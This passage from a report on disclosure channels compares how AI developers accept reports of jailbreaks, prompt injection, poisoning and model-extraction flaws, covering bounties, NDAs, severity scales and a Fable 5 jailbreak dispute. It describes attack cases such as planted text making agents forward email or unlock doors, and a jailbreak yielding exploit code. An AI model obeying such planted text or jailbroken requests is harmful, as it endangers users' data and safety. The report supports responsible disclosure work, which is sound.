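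Google is therefore right that it can't promise to eliminate jailbreaks, and a company may reasonably refuse to pay for each one because there will always be more. That doesn't justify refusing reports of serious ones. Companies want to hear about bugs in ordinary software even though nobody expects to find them all. Peng and colleagues' method also needs an example of a jailbreak before it can block anything. If a developer's own monitoring misses a jailbreak, an outside report may be the only way to get that example before an attacker has used the jailbreak widely.

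### Applications built on another company's model

All of this assumes the report reaches someone who can fix the flaw. Many AI products run on a model that another company developed, and the person using the product may not know which one. The first check for the airline chatbot, trying the same request in the model developer's own product, gives only a partial answer. The application may use an older version of the model or one its maker has tuned further, and Brown and Jaycox's experience suggests small differences like these can hide a flaw. Asking the chatbot what model it runs on doesn't help much, because models often get this wrong.

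Sometimes the model's developer and the application's maker can each fix part of the problem. If planted text makes an email assistant forward private messages, the developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, and the maker can require the user to approve each message before it goes out. The maker's fix is often quicker and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, a coding tool, patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run any code the attacker chose, even though Cursor's disclosure policy didn't mention AI flaws. So an AI flaw is worth reporting even when the policy doesn't mention such flaws.

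The application's maker is usually the better first contact, since it knows which model it uses and holds the logs. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model's developer, or say which AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those developers' policies. Until that becomes normal, the researcher can ask the maker to name the model and to confirm in writing that it has passed the report on. A researcher who finds a biological weapons jailbreak shouldn't wait for that confirmation. If they have good reason to think they know which model it is, they should contact its developer at the same time, after checking that the application maker's terms don't forbid it.

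## The reporting channels of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each pay anyone who finds a conventional security vulnerability in their systems. Each also pays for biological weapons jailbreaks, but only from people who have been accepted into a closed programme and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The companies differ most in what they offer someone outside those programmes who finds a jailbreak. Anthropic has a public form, an email address and, for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks, an open programme on HackerOne. OpenAI has a general feedback form.

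### OpenAI

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it, and pay | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty, on Bugcrowd | Conventional vulnerabilities | Anyone; up to $100,000 | Secret until OpenAI allows release, which it aims to do within 90 days | Aims for three working days | Rules July 2024; reply time November 2025; reward 2026 |
| Safety bounty, on Bugcrowd | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Anyone; up to $7,500 | As for the security bounty | None stated | March 2026 |
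| Bio Bounty, on a private platform | Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons | Accepted applicants; $50,000 | NDA | None stated | July 2026 |
| Model behaviour feedback form, on OpenAI's site | Jailbreaks and other bad output | Anyone; unpaid | None stated | None stated | July 2024 |
| disclosure@openai.com | Questions about the rules; research papers on model safety | Anyone; OpenAI occasionally rewards a paper | None stated | None stated | November 2025; papers July 2024 |
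| Encrypted report, on OpenAI's site | Security incidents | Anyone; no payment offered | The sender may set no conditions | None stated | June 2026 |

The security bounty's top reward was $20,000 in July 2024. DIGIT put it at $100,000 when the safety bounty opened. Other terms may have changed too, so a researcher should check the current rules. In the 2024 version, OpenAI put a warning in capitals not to skim both before and after the part about model problems, presumably because many people had been sending jailbreaks anyway. A jailbreak counted only if it had a security effect that OpenAI could verify directly. Getting ChatGPT to run code didn't count either, because that is a feature. Anyone who thought their code had escaped its sealed environment had to include a line of system information showing where it was running.

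OpenAI opened the safety bounty on 25 March 2026 for harmful flaws that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Staff can move reports between the two bounties, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one should lose little. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, but may pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The top reward goes to severe, consistently reproducible flaws reported with a recommended fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

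The requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time may be less strict than it looks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another of the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. Someone whose attack works one time in ten can therefore still make a case, most obviously with a count of successes and failures over many attempts.

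The same post, written while OpenAI was still offering $25,000 for biology jailbreaks, reports that the safety bounty had rewarded only six findings since July 2025. That period began some months before the bounty's public launch. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, which was also the minimum, so every payout in that period must have been $250. The post calls robust systems the most likely explanation, but says poor publicity or grudging assessment can't be ruled out because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejects.

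OpenAI (2025) also explains when it gives a flaw a number in the CVE catalogue, which it has the authority to do for its own products. It gives no numbers to jailbreaks. It generally numbers important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software that people install, but not faults on its own servers. A flaw in a desktop app can therefore get a number, while a leak between ChatGPT accounts normally won't, even if the leak is worse. This makes some sense, because users have to update an app themselves but can do nothing about a server, but it leaves many serious flaws in ChatGPT out of the catalogue.

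### Anthropic

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it, and pay | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty and direct submission form, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Anyone not under US sanctions; paid | Secret until Anthropic confirms in writing | Three working days | May 2026 |
| modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Anyone; no payment offered | None stated | None stated | May 2026 |
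| usersafety@anthropic.com | The same | Anyone; no payment offered | None stated | None stated | February 2025, unchanged in July 2026 |
| Model safety bounty, on HackerOne | Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons | Accepted applicants; up to $35,000 | NDA, including for fixed jailbreaks | None stated | Undated; NDA terms in force in August 2026 |
| Public jailbreak form, on Anthropic's help site | Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons | Anyone; no payment offered | None stated | Seven days, if the jailbreak succeeds | Undated; opened May 2025 |
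| Cyber jailbreak programme, on HackerOne | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Anyone; unpaid | Finder agrees publication date with Anthropic | None stated | Terms August 2026; scope November 2026 |
| Content report form | Shared Claude material that breaks the law or Anthropic's rules | Anyone; no payment offered | None stated | None stated | June 2025 |

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme and directed researchers to the paid security bounty. The direct submission form is also the only contact in Anthropic's security.txt file, which expires on 31 December 2026. The bounty's rules are stricter than those for most email channels. Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report and a working demonstration, and may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or written by AI. It pays only the first person to report a flaw. In May it also warned that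 it was already reworking the permission step for running commands in its coding tool, Claude Code, so it would probably close reports about bypassing that step as duplicates.

Anthropic lists two addresses for reporting a jailbreak. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), linked from security.txt, gives usersafety@anthropic.com, while the HackerOne rules, which are 15 months newer, give modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. The newer address is the better first choice, and a reporter can send a short note to the older one if nobody replies. Anthropic wants enough detail to reproduce the problem, but for a weapons jailbreak that is too much to put in a first unencrypted email.

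Neither document clearly protects people who send reports. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its security policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports but does not say whether the promise covers the people who send them. OpenAI was clearer in 2024, when it refused to pay for jailbreaks but explicitly extended its safe harbour to research on model problems.

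Anthropic's closed programme has grown from a series of short trials. The top reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, when researchers had about a week to test filters that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The current programme has no end date. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted researchers get free access to a model with the current filters and a set of harmful biological questions to try to make it answer. Anthropic sets the payment at its sole discretion, using an internal marking scheme based on how accurate and detailed the answers are.

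Anthropic's *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* directs people to the content report form to request the removal of a shared Claude conversation that contains illegal material. Removing the conversation doesn't fix the model, so anyone who knows how Claude came to produce the material should report that separately.

### Whether the programmes cover newer models

By December 2026 the companies' newest public models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both later than the models named in these programmes. This does not affect the security bounties, which cover websites, apps and accounts regardless of which model is in use.

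Anthropic's model safety bounty should cover new models automatically, because it gives researchers access to filters from the company's "latest, most advanced model". It is less certain that OpenAI's biology bounty will do the same. The previous version covered GPT-5.5 in a single desktop app and accepted applications for two months (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). The winning entry had to be one prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent, doubled the reward to $50,000 and said it would cover frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward" (OpenAI, 2026). That wording should include GPT-6, but OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope, so an outsider can't be sure without asking.

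The cyber jailbreak programme has the narrowest scope. On 22 November 2026, Anthropic still described it as a place to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and mentioned no later version. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in Fable 5.2 should ask whether the programme covers it before sending details, because the programme's permission to publish may not apply to other models. If the programme doesn't cover it, the researcher can use the general jailbreak address.

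### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic created the cyber jailbreak programme after a dispute over a single report. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only selected partners received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Outside testers had already tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in a public bounty. SC Media reported that they made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

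Herrera and Nolan (2026) of Fortune report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were stress-testing the model within days of the launch. The researchers found prompts that made it identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was soon in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

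On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that anyone defending a system would ask.

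In a later comparison by Anthropic, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic says it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a prompt that gets past them will usually produce something harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and says the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past the filters.

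Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, and it was Anthropic that showed the report to Moussouris. But the comparison with other models is specific enough for others to check. The government also changed its position, at least in practice. It let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter that blocks the Amazon technique.

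Along with the return, Anthropic announced the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and a team to watch its "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock. It didn't list those channels or say how quickly the team would answer. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so officials may learn of a researcher's report if it is serious.

A better contact list probably wouldn't have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had published an address for reporting jailbreaks a month before the launch, and a major investor had little need for one. The dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that.

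### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic has proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, an early draft that it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

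| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output good enough to speed up experts significantly | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few good answers |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
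| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

The first and third axes measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker valuable help but takes weeks of careful prompting to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if a fix was unlikely soon. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. This would apply, for example, if a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today.

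By that rule, Anthropic's comparison would put the Amazon jailbreak at CJS-0. This result is convenient for the company that drafted the scale, but the rule is sound, because blocking help in one model does little good if anyone can already get the same help elsewhere. Its weakness is that other AI models count as existing tools. If four companies' models all gave dangerous help once jailbroken, each company could point to the other three and score its own jailbreak at zero. The final standard should therefore count only what other models do without a jailbreak.

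Because the scale counts discoverability, a researcher who keeps a technique secret lowers its score. The lower score is a reasonable measure of the danger today but a poor guide to how quickly the company should act, since someone else may find the same technique next week. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't help a researcher judge a biological weapons jailbreak. For now it is useful mainly as a guide to writing a report. In a good report, the researcher would say which other models they tried, how many kinds of task the technique works on, how many attempts it took and who else knows about it.

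Some jailbreaks are outside the programme. Anthropic lists ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for hiding from antivirus software among the uses it always tries to block, so a jailbreak that produces any of these is worth reporting. But it doesn't consider revealing Claude's system prompt a security risk, because it publishes the prompt.

### What the non-disclosure agreements forbid

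The two closed biology programmes place similar limits on what participants may disclose. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal jailbreaks (even fixed ones), the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, including jailbreaks that the participants themselves aren't allowed to mention.

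Anthropic's other two HackerOne programmes are much more open. In the security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to agree the timing with them, though they must wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone that the flaw exists. The cyber jailbreak programme requires no NDA, and both programmes let researchers report similar flaws to other companies.

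Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's cyber and biology programmes to outside pressure, because the open cyber programme appeared just after the government had shut down a model. The timing supports their explanation, but there is also a good reason to treat biology more strictly. The biology test questions show which information Anthropic considers most dangerous, and they would be useless for future tests if they leaked. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not to hide the fact that a jailbreak existed.

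The terms may also put off the people these programmes need. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in the area but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many capable researchers stay away, and neither company appears to have published how many people decline.

### Reporting a weapons jailbreak without joining a bounty

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information related to biological threats, and mentions no application or NDA. The form dates from May 2025, more than a year before Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay. Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) said the company would also accept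 jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that the form gave a specific biological question for the model to answer, and that Anthropic promised to get in touch within seven days if the jailbreak succeeded.

The form doesn't accept jailbreaks for chemical or nuclear weapons, or jailbreaks that work for only a single biological question, so those have to go to the general jailbreak address. Anthropic's help page also gives the sender no safe harbour and no date after which they may publish. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak does have somewhere private to send it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave could fairly say that the terms on which Anthropic accepts reports aren't what they mean by safe.

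They are closer to the truth about OpenAI. In 2024, the feedback form was open to everyone, and OpenAI told people to report jailbreaks there. In its 2025 CVE policy, the company mentioned "dedicated channels" for safety problems but didn't name them. Someone who won't sign the Bio Bounty's agreement can write to disclosure@openai.com, leave out the prompt and the output, and ask for a secure way to send them. If OpenAI doesn't answer, they can then contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

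A researcher should decide whether they want to publish before applying to either closed programme. At Anthropic, a universal jailbreak could earn up to $35,000 under an NDA. Reporting the same jailbreak through the public form pays nothing but requires no NDA.

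## The reporting channels of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI and open-weight developers

Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI pay outsiders who report conventional security flaws, but their public bounties don't pay for jailbreaks. Microsoft takes jailbreak reports through the same portal as everything else, SpaceXAI has a separate mailbox for them, and Google has people use a button inside the product. Developers that let anyone download their models can fix a reported flaw in the next version, but not in the copies people already have.

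### Google

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it, and pay | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Reward Program, on Google's own site | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in which an AI model plays an essential part | Anyone; up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Reasonable notice before publication | None in the launch announcement | October 2025; notice rule December 2024 |
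| "Bad response" button in the Gemini app | Inaccurate or unsafe answers | Anyone signed in; unpaid | None stated | None | April 2026 |
| "Report a problem" in the Gemini app | General faults, with a screenshot | Anyone signed in; unpaid | None stated | None stated | April 2026 |
| "Report legal issue" in the Gemini app | Answers that break the law | Gemini users; unpaid | None stated | No guarantee of action | April 2026; tested August 2026 |
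| Likeness complaint form | Images and videos of the complainant made with Google's AI | Adults who pass a selfie check; unpaid | None stated | Confirmation of receipt only | Undated |
| Illegal content and child safety forms | Unlawful or abusive material on Google's products | Anyone; unpaid | None stated | None stated | Undated |

Google opened its AI bug bounty programme in October 2025 to take over the AI flaws that its older abuse programme had covered. A flaw qualifies if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A broken login on a page that also has a chatbot doesn't qualify, because it is an ordinary website bug.

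Google accepts reports of planted text that causes harmful actions, such as deleting a victim's files, although news reports of the launch listed prompt injection among the exclusions. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of the company's own examples: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster that Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented at DEF CON in 2026, also says the programme covers stolen data and harmful actions caused by "indirect prompt injection", or planted text. The prompt injection exclusion therefore applies to prompts that only change what the model says.

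Google's rewards depend on both the product and the type of attack. SecurityWeek reported that Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data if the flaw is in Search, Gemini or a main Workspace application such as Gmail, and up to $15,000 if it is in a second-tier product such as AI Studio. Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal a model's complete confidential parameters or shut other users out of an AI service.

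The programme is open to everyone, but invited researchers seem to have earned most of the money. In the first year of AI rewards, to December 2024, Google received over 140 reports and paid a little more than $50,000, about $360 per report. According to Brown and Jaycox, roughly one report in six led to a fix or other mitigation, much as in Google's other programmes. In April 2025 Google held an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is around $5,700 per report. By October Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for AI flaws, and if that includes the Tokyo event, nearly all of it was paid there. The average payment in Tokyo may have been higher because Google invited the people most likely to find serious flaws.

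Google restricts disclosure much less than the closed biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic do. Researchers who want a reward have to give it time to fix the flaw, but Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google doesn't try to control what researchers disclose or how. Some researchers send Google their drafts before publishing, and its staff comment on them.

In October 2026 Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its separate programme for open-source software. Invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes the pause as temporary and notes that Google had complained in March about reports of bugs that an AI had invented.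 Anyone who finds a flaw in Google's open-source code should check whether the programme has reopened before preparing a submission.

### Trying out Google's feedback buttons

For jailbreaks and harmful answers, Google relies on the buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them in 2026, the thumbs-down button let them label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. The other option was a legal complaint form, where users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Google warns on the form that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Barton-Cooper and Gleave concluded that neither route suits a serious jailbreak involving weapons, partly because a user can flag a particular answer but can't describe the method behind it.

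That last criticism may be too strong. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, as of April 2026, users can type additional feedback after pressing the button and attach the files they had uploaded. "Report a problem" also has a text box. Unless Google removed these boxes by August, someone with a personal account can explain a jailbreak there. Users with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add comments to the button, so an academic may have to switch to a personal account.

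A bigger weakness is that the sender gets no reply. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the sender's account. This protects the sender's privacy, but probably also means that a reviewer who can't reproduce the jailbreak has nobody to ask, so the first message should include everything needed to repeat it. That much detail would be risky in a first email to an unverified address, but the button is inside Google's own product, so the report is unlikely to reach a stranger.

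Feedback on Gemini sends Google the conversation and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps, and trained staff may read it. A researcher who tests Gemini from an everyday account could send them private email by accident. Using a new account with no connected apps avoids this. Workspace has its own report button, which attaches the documents and emails that Gemini used as context, so an employee should get permission before using it on confidential work.

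Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox say this allows academics, journalists and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the buttons. The exception protects researchers less than a safe harbour would, because it doesn't include a promise from Google not to sue.

A researcher who finds a weapons jailbreak can use the button and also send the AI reward programme a short notice that leaves out the prompt and the output. Google's staff may close the notice as out of scope, but they will have someone to contact. The researcher will also have a record of telling the company, which would help if the researcher later went to a coordinator.

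### Google's routes for illegal material

Someone who finds illegal material on a Google service should use the company's illegal content form, or the child safety form if the material involves a child. Google's *Find content feedback, and reporting and appeals tools* lists both forms. The person reporting the material does not need to know how it was made.

The likeness form is for people reporting that someone has used Google's AI to make an image or video of them without consent. Complainants must give their full legal name and country and pass a live selfie check, so anyone who can't pass the check, or lives where Google doesn't offer it, can't use the form. They can upload one image or video, and the form won't go through if Google's automated system classifies the file as not made with its tools. If the complaint succeeds, Google may block the account of the person who made the file,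 but the complainant has to make a separate request to have copies removed from the web.

### Microsoft

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it, and pay | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot bounty, through Microsoft's Researcher Portal | Security flaws in the consumer version of Copilot | Eligible researchers with a personal account; $250 to $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure | None on the bounty page | April 2026 |
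| "AI derived harm" option in the same portal | Harmful content, including the results of jailbreaks | Anyone; normally unpaid | None stated | None stated | April 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty | Security flaws in the workplace version of Copilot | Participants in one hacking event; $250 to $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure | None stated | 17 February to 18 March 2026 |

Researchers can report flaws in Microsoft's AI through the portal of the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles flaws in all the company's products. They choose "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs" as the product, describe the attack and include the conversation's ID, which Copilot shows when the user types "/id". For harmful content, they select "AI derived harm" as the security impact, but MSRC doesn't accept child sexual abuse material.

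The conversation ID weakens Google's case for relying on buttons, which is that they record the context its staff need. Microsoft's staff can presumably use the ID to look up much the same context, and they can also write back to the person who sent the report. Google could do this too by showing a reference number after the user presses the button.

If Microsoft counts as a frontier developer, its portal is also a counterexample to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only such developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. However, Microsoft promises no payment for content reports and gives no deadline for acting on them.

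Copilot has run on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* refers vulnerabilities in those models to OpenAI. If a jailbreak works in both Copilot and ChatGPT, the researcher should report it to both companies. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, a leaked system prompt, or a model that only simulates running code.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays most for conventional software flaws. The top award for code injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run their own program, is $30,000. For "inference manipulation", Microsoft's category for prompt injection, it is $8,000, less than half of what Google offers for an attack that changes a victim's Gmail account. A critical prompt injection earns $8,000 with a high-quality report and $2,000 with a poor one. If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the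 highest. A researcher whose planted text exposes another user's data therefore has reason to explain why the flaw might also count as information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000.

Microsoft launched the programme in October 2023 and had revised its terms 15 times by April 2026. For example, it began paying for moderate flaws in February 2025 and stopped paying for one category of AI flaw that September.

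### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for AI flaws so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss the impact of flaws in the same terms. Besides prompt injection, it covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out something the attacker shouldn't know. Microsoft counts these attacks only if the attacker can be confident enough of the result, so a lucky guess about someone's medical record doesn't qualify. The ratings below date from November 2024.

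| Attack | What the attacker learns | Rating if the information is confidential | Rating if it is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | How to build a working copy of the model | Critical | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | The contents of individual training records | Important | Low |
| Attribute inference | A missing sensitive detail in a record | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | What other users typed | Important | Low |
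| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low |
| Prompt extraction | The model's system prompt | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Microsoft thus rates the theft of its own confidential model above the theft of a customer's confidential conversation. This is partly justified, because a stolen model can't be recovered and the thief can practise attacks on it in private, whereas one extracted message may affect only one person. But an attack that reliably exposes other people's messages could affect millions, so a researcher who finds one should say how many users it could affect.

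The 2024 classification also covered poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Microsoft rated it critical if the model's output affected other people and low if it affected only the attacker. Microsoft dropped poisoning from the Copilot awards in September 2025, saying that it wanted the bounty to match the classification. Someone who finds poisoned data can still report it through the portal, but shouldn't count on payment under the Copilot programme.

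The workplace version of Copilot may have access to more sensitive information, since it can read a company's email and files. Microsoft limited its 2026 bounty for it to participants in a live hacking event and ended the bounty after a month. Anyone else who finds a leak in it can use the same portal and ask whether Microsoft's standard awards apply.

### Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it, and pay | Confidentiality | Promised reply | Date of terms |
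|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's bug bounty, on its own site | Privacy and security flaws, including extraction of training data | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | July 2025; jailbreaks still excluded August 2026 |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SpaceXAI's bounty on HackerOne, or vulnerabilities@x.ai | Security flaws in its products | Anyone; $250 to $20,000 | None stated | None stated | February 2026 |
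| safety@x.ai | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and other model behaviour | Anyone; no payment offered | None stated | None stated | February 2026; address still in use August 2026 |

Meta handles AI flaws through its general bug bounty. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as getting a model to reveal its training data. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, so the best place to start when reporting a harmful answer from its assistant is the reporting option in the product. For a model downloaded from Meta, the licence or documentation is a better place to look for a contact.

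Amazon may have reporting channels, but they had not been checked by December 2026. A researcher can look for them in the same way as for any other company, starting with security.txt. Amazon also sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI, so the right recipient depends on the flaw. If one Bedrock customer can read another's data, the report should go to Amazon. If a Claude model on Bedrock gives weapons instructions, the report should go to Anthropic, and also to Amazon if it could block the requests on its own service.

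Both SpaceXAI addresses come from the company's security.txt file, which expired in June 2026. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted a line from the company's bounty rules that still directed model issues to the safety address. This is some evidence that the address is still valid, although Barton-Cooper's report to it got only an automatic reply.

xAI set out four paid levels of severity for product flaws, from $250–$750 for a low one to $10,000–$20,000 for a critical one. It doesn't accept a video as the only proof, or a flaw that people can exploit only against themselves. Every report must include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate flaws by factors such as how much data they expose and whether they disrupt a service. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions does neither, so it would score close to zero. This is another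 reason to send it to the safety team.

The terms in the file offer no safe harbour and cap the company's liability to a researcher in a bounty dispute at $200. Researchers who worry about legal risk may want to read the HackerOne policy before they test anything.

### Open-weight developers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai release models this way. Some developers with large closed products, including Google and Meta, also release open-weight models.

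In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Either company could still have had an ordinary security contact, which the institute did not count. The current channels of all five developers have not been checked for this report, nor have those of Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. A researcher can look first in the developer's security.txt, then in the model's licence and model card. If the developer also runs a chat app or sells access to the model, that service may have a separate security contact.

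Whether it is worth reporting a flaw in downloaded weights depends largely on who would exploit it.

| Flaw | Who runs the affected copy | What a report can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Often the attacker | Better filters on hosted services and a safer next version |
| Prompt injection | The victim | A new version or a workaround that the victim wants to install |
| Malicious code hidden in a model file | The victim | Removal of the file and a warning to people who downloaded it |
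| Bug in the software that runs the model | The victim | An ordinary security patch |

Reporting a jailbreak in an open-weight model can do little about private copies. Someone who has the weights can remove any filter around the model and retrain it to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. Reporting still helps where a company runs the model for the public, because that company can block the technique on its own servers. The developer may also respond by leaving dangerous material out of the next model's training data, which would do more good than teaching the model to refuse.

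Prompt injection is different because the people running the model want the fix. Suppose planted text makes an open-weight model forward a user's email. The developer can train a version that resists the attack, but every business using the old one has to learn about the new version, test it and switch. A business that has retrained the old version on its own data would have to retrain the new one too. A useful report therefore includes a workaround that doesn't depend on new weights, such as having the user approve each outgoing message.

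This makes it harder to decide when to publish, because some people will still be using the old copy years later. The best compromise is probably to agree on a publication date with the developer, tell the largest companies that host the model before then, and publish the workaround first. Never publishing the flaw would leave small operators unaware of the problem.

Flaws are easier to reproduce in open-weight models because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a closed model may change before its developer tries to reproduce the flaw. The researcher can name the exact file and settings, and the developer can run the same prompt repeatedly on an identical copy. Researchers should also state which software ran the model and whether their copy was compressed to fit a smaller computer, since compression can change a model's answers.

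### What a host can do

A site like Hugging Face stores model files that other people made. It can take down a file, restrict who may download it or attach a warning, but it can't retrain the model or remove copies that people have already downloaded. If a file contains malicious code, the host should be the first contact, because each further download puts another person at risk. If the flaw is in the model's behavior, the developer is the better first contact, and the host can help if the developer doesn't respond.

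Anyone can upload an altered version of a popular model, often under a similar name. The researcher should check whether the developer's own account published the file, and repeat the test on the original model. If only the altered version has the flaw, the original developer can't fix it. Hugging Face's model pages also have a public discussion area where researchers can ask who maintains a model, but they shouldn't post details of an unfixed flaw there.

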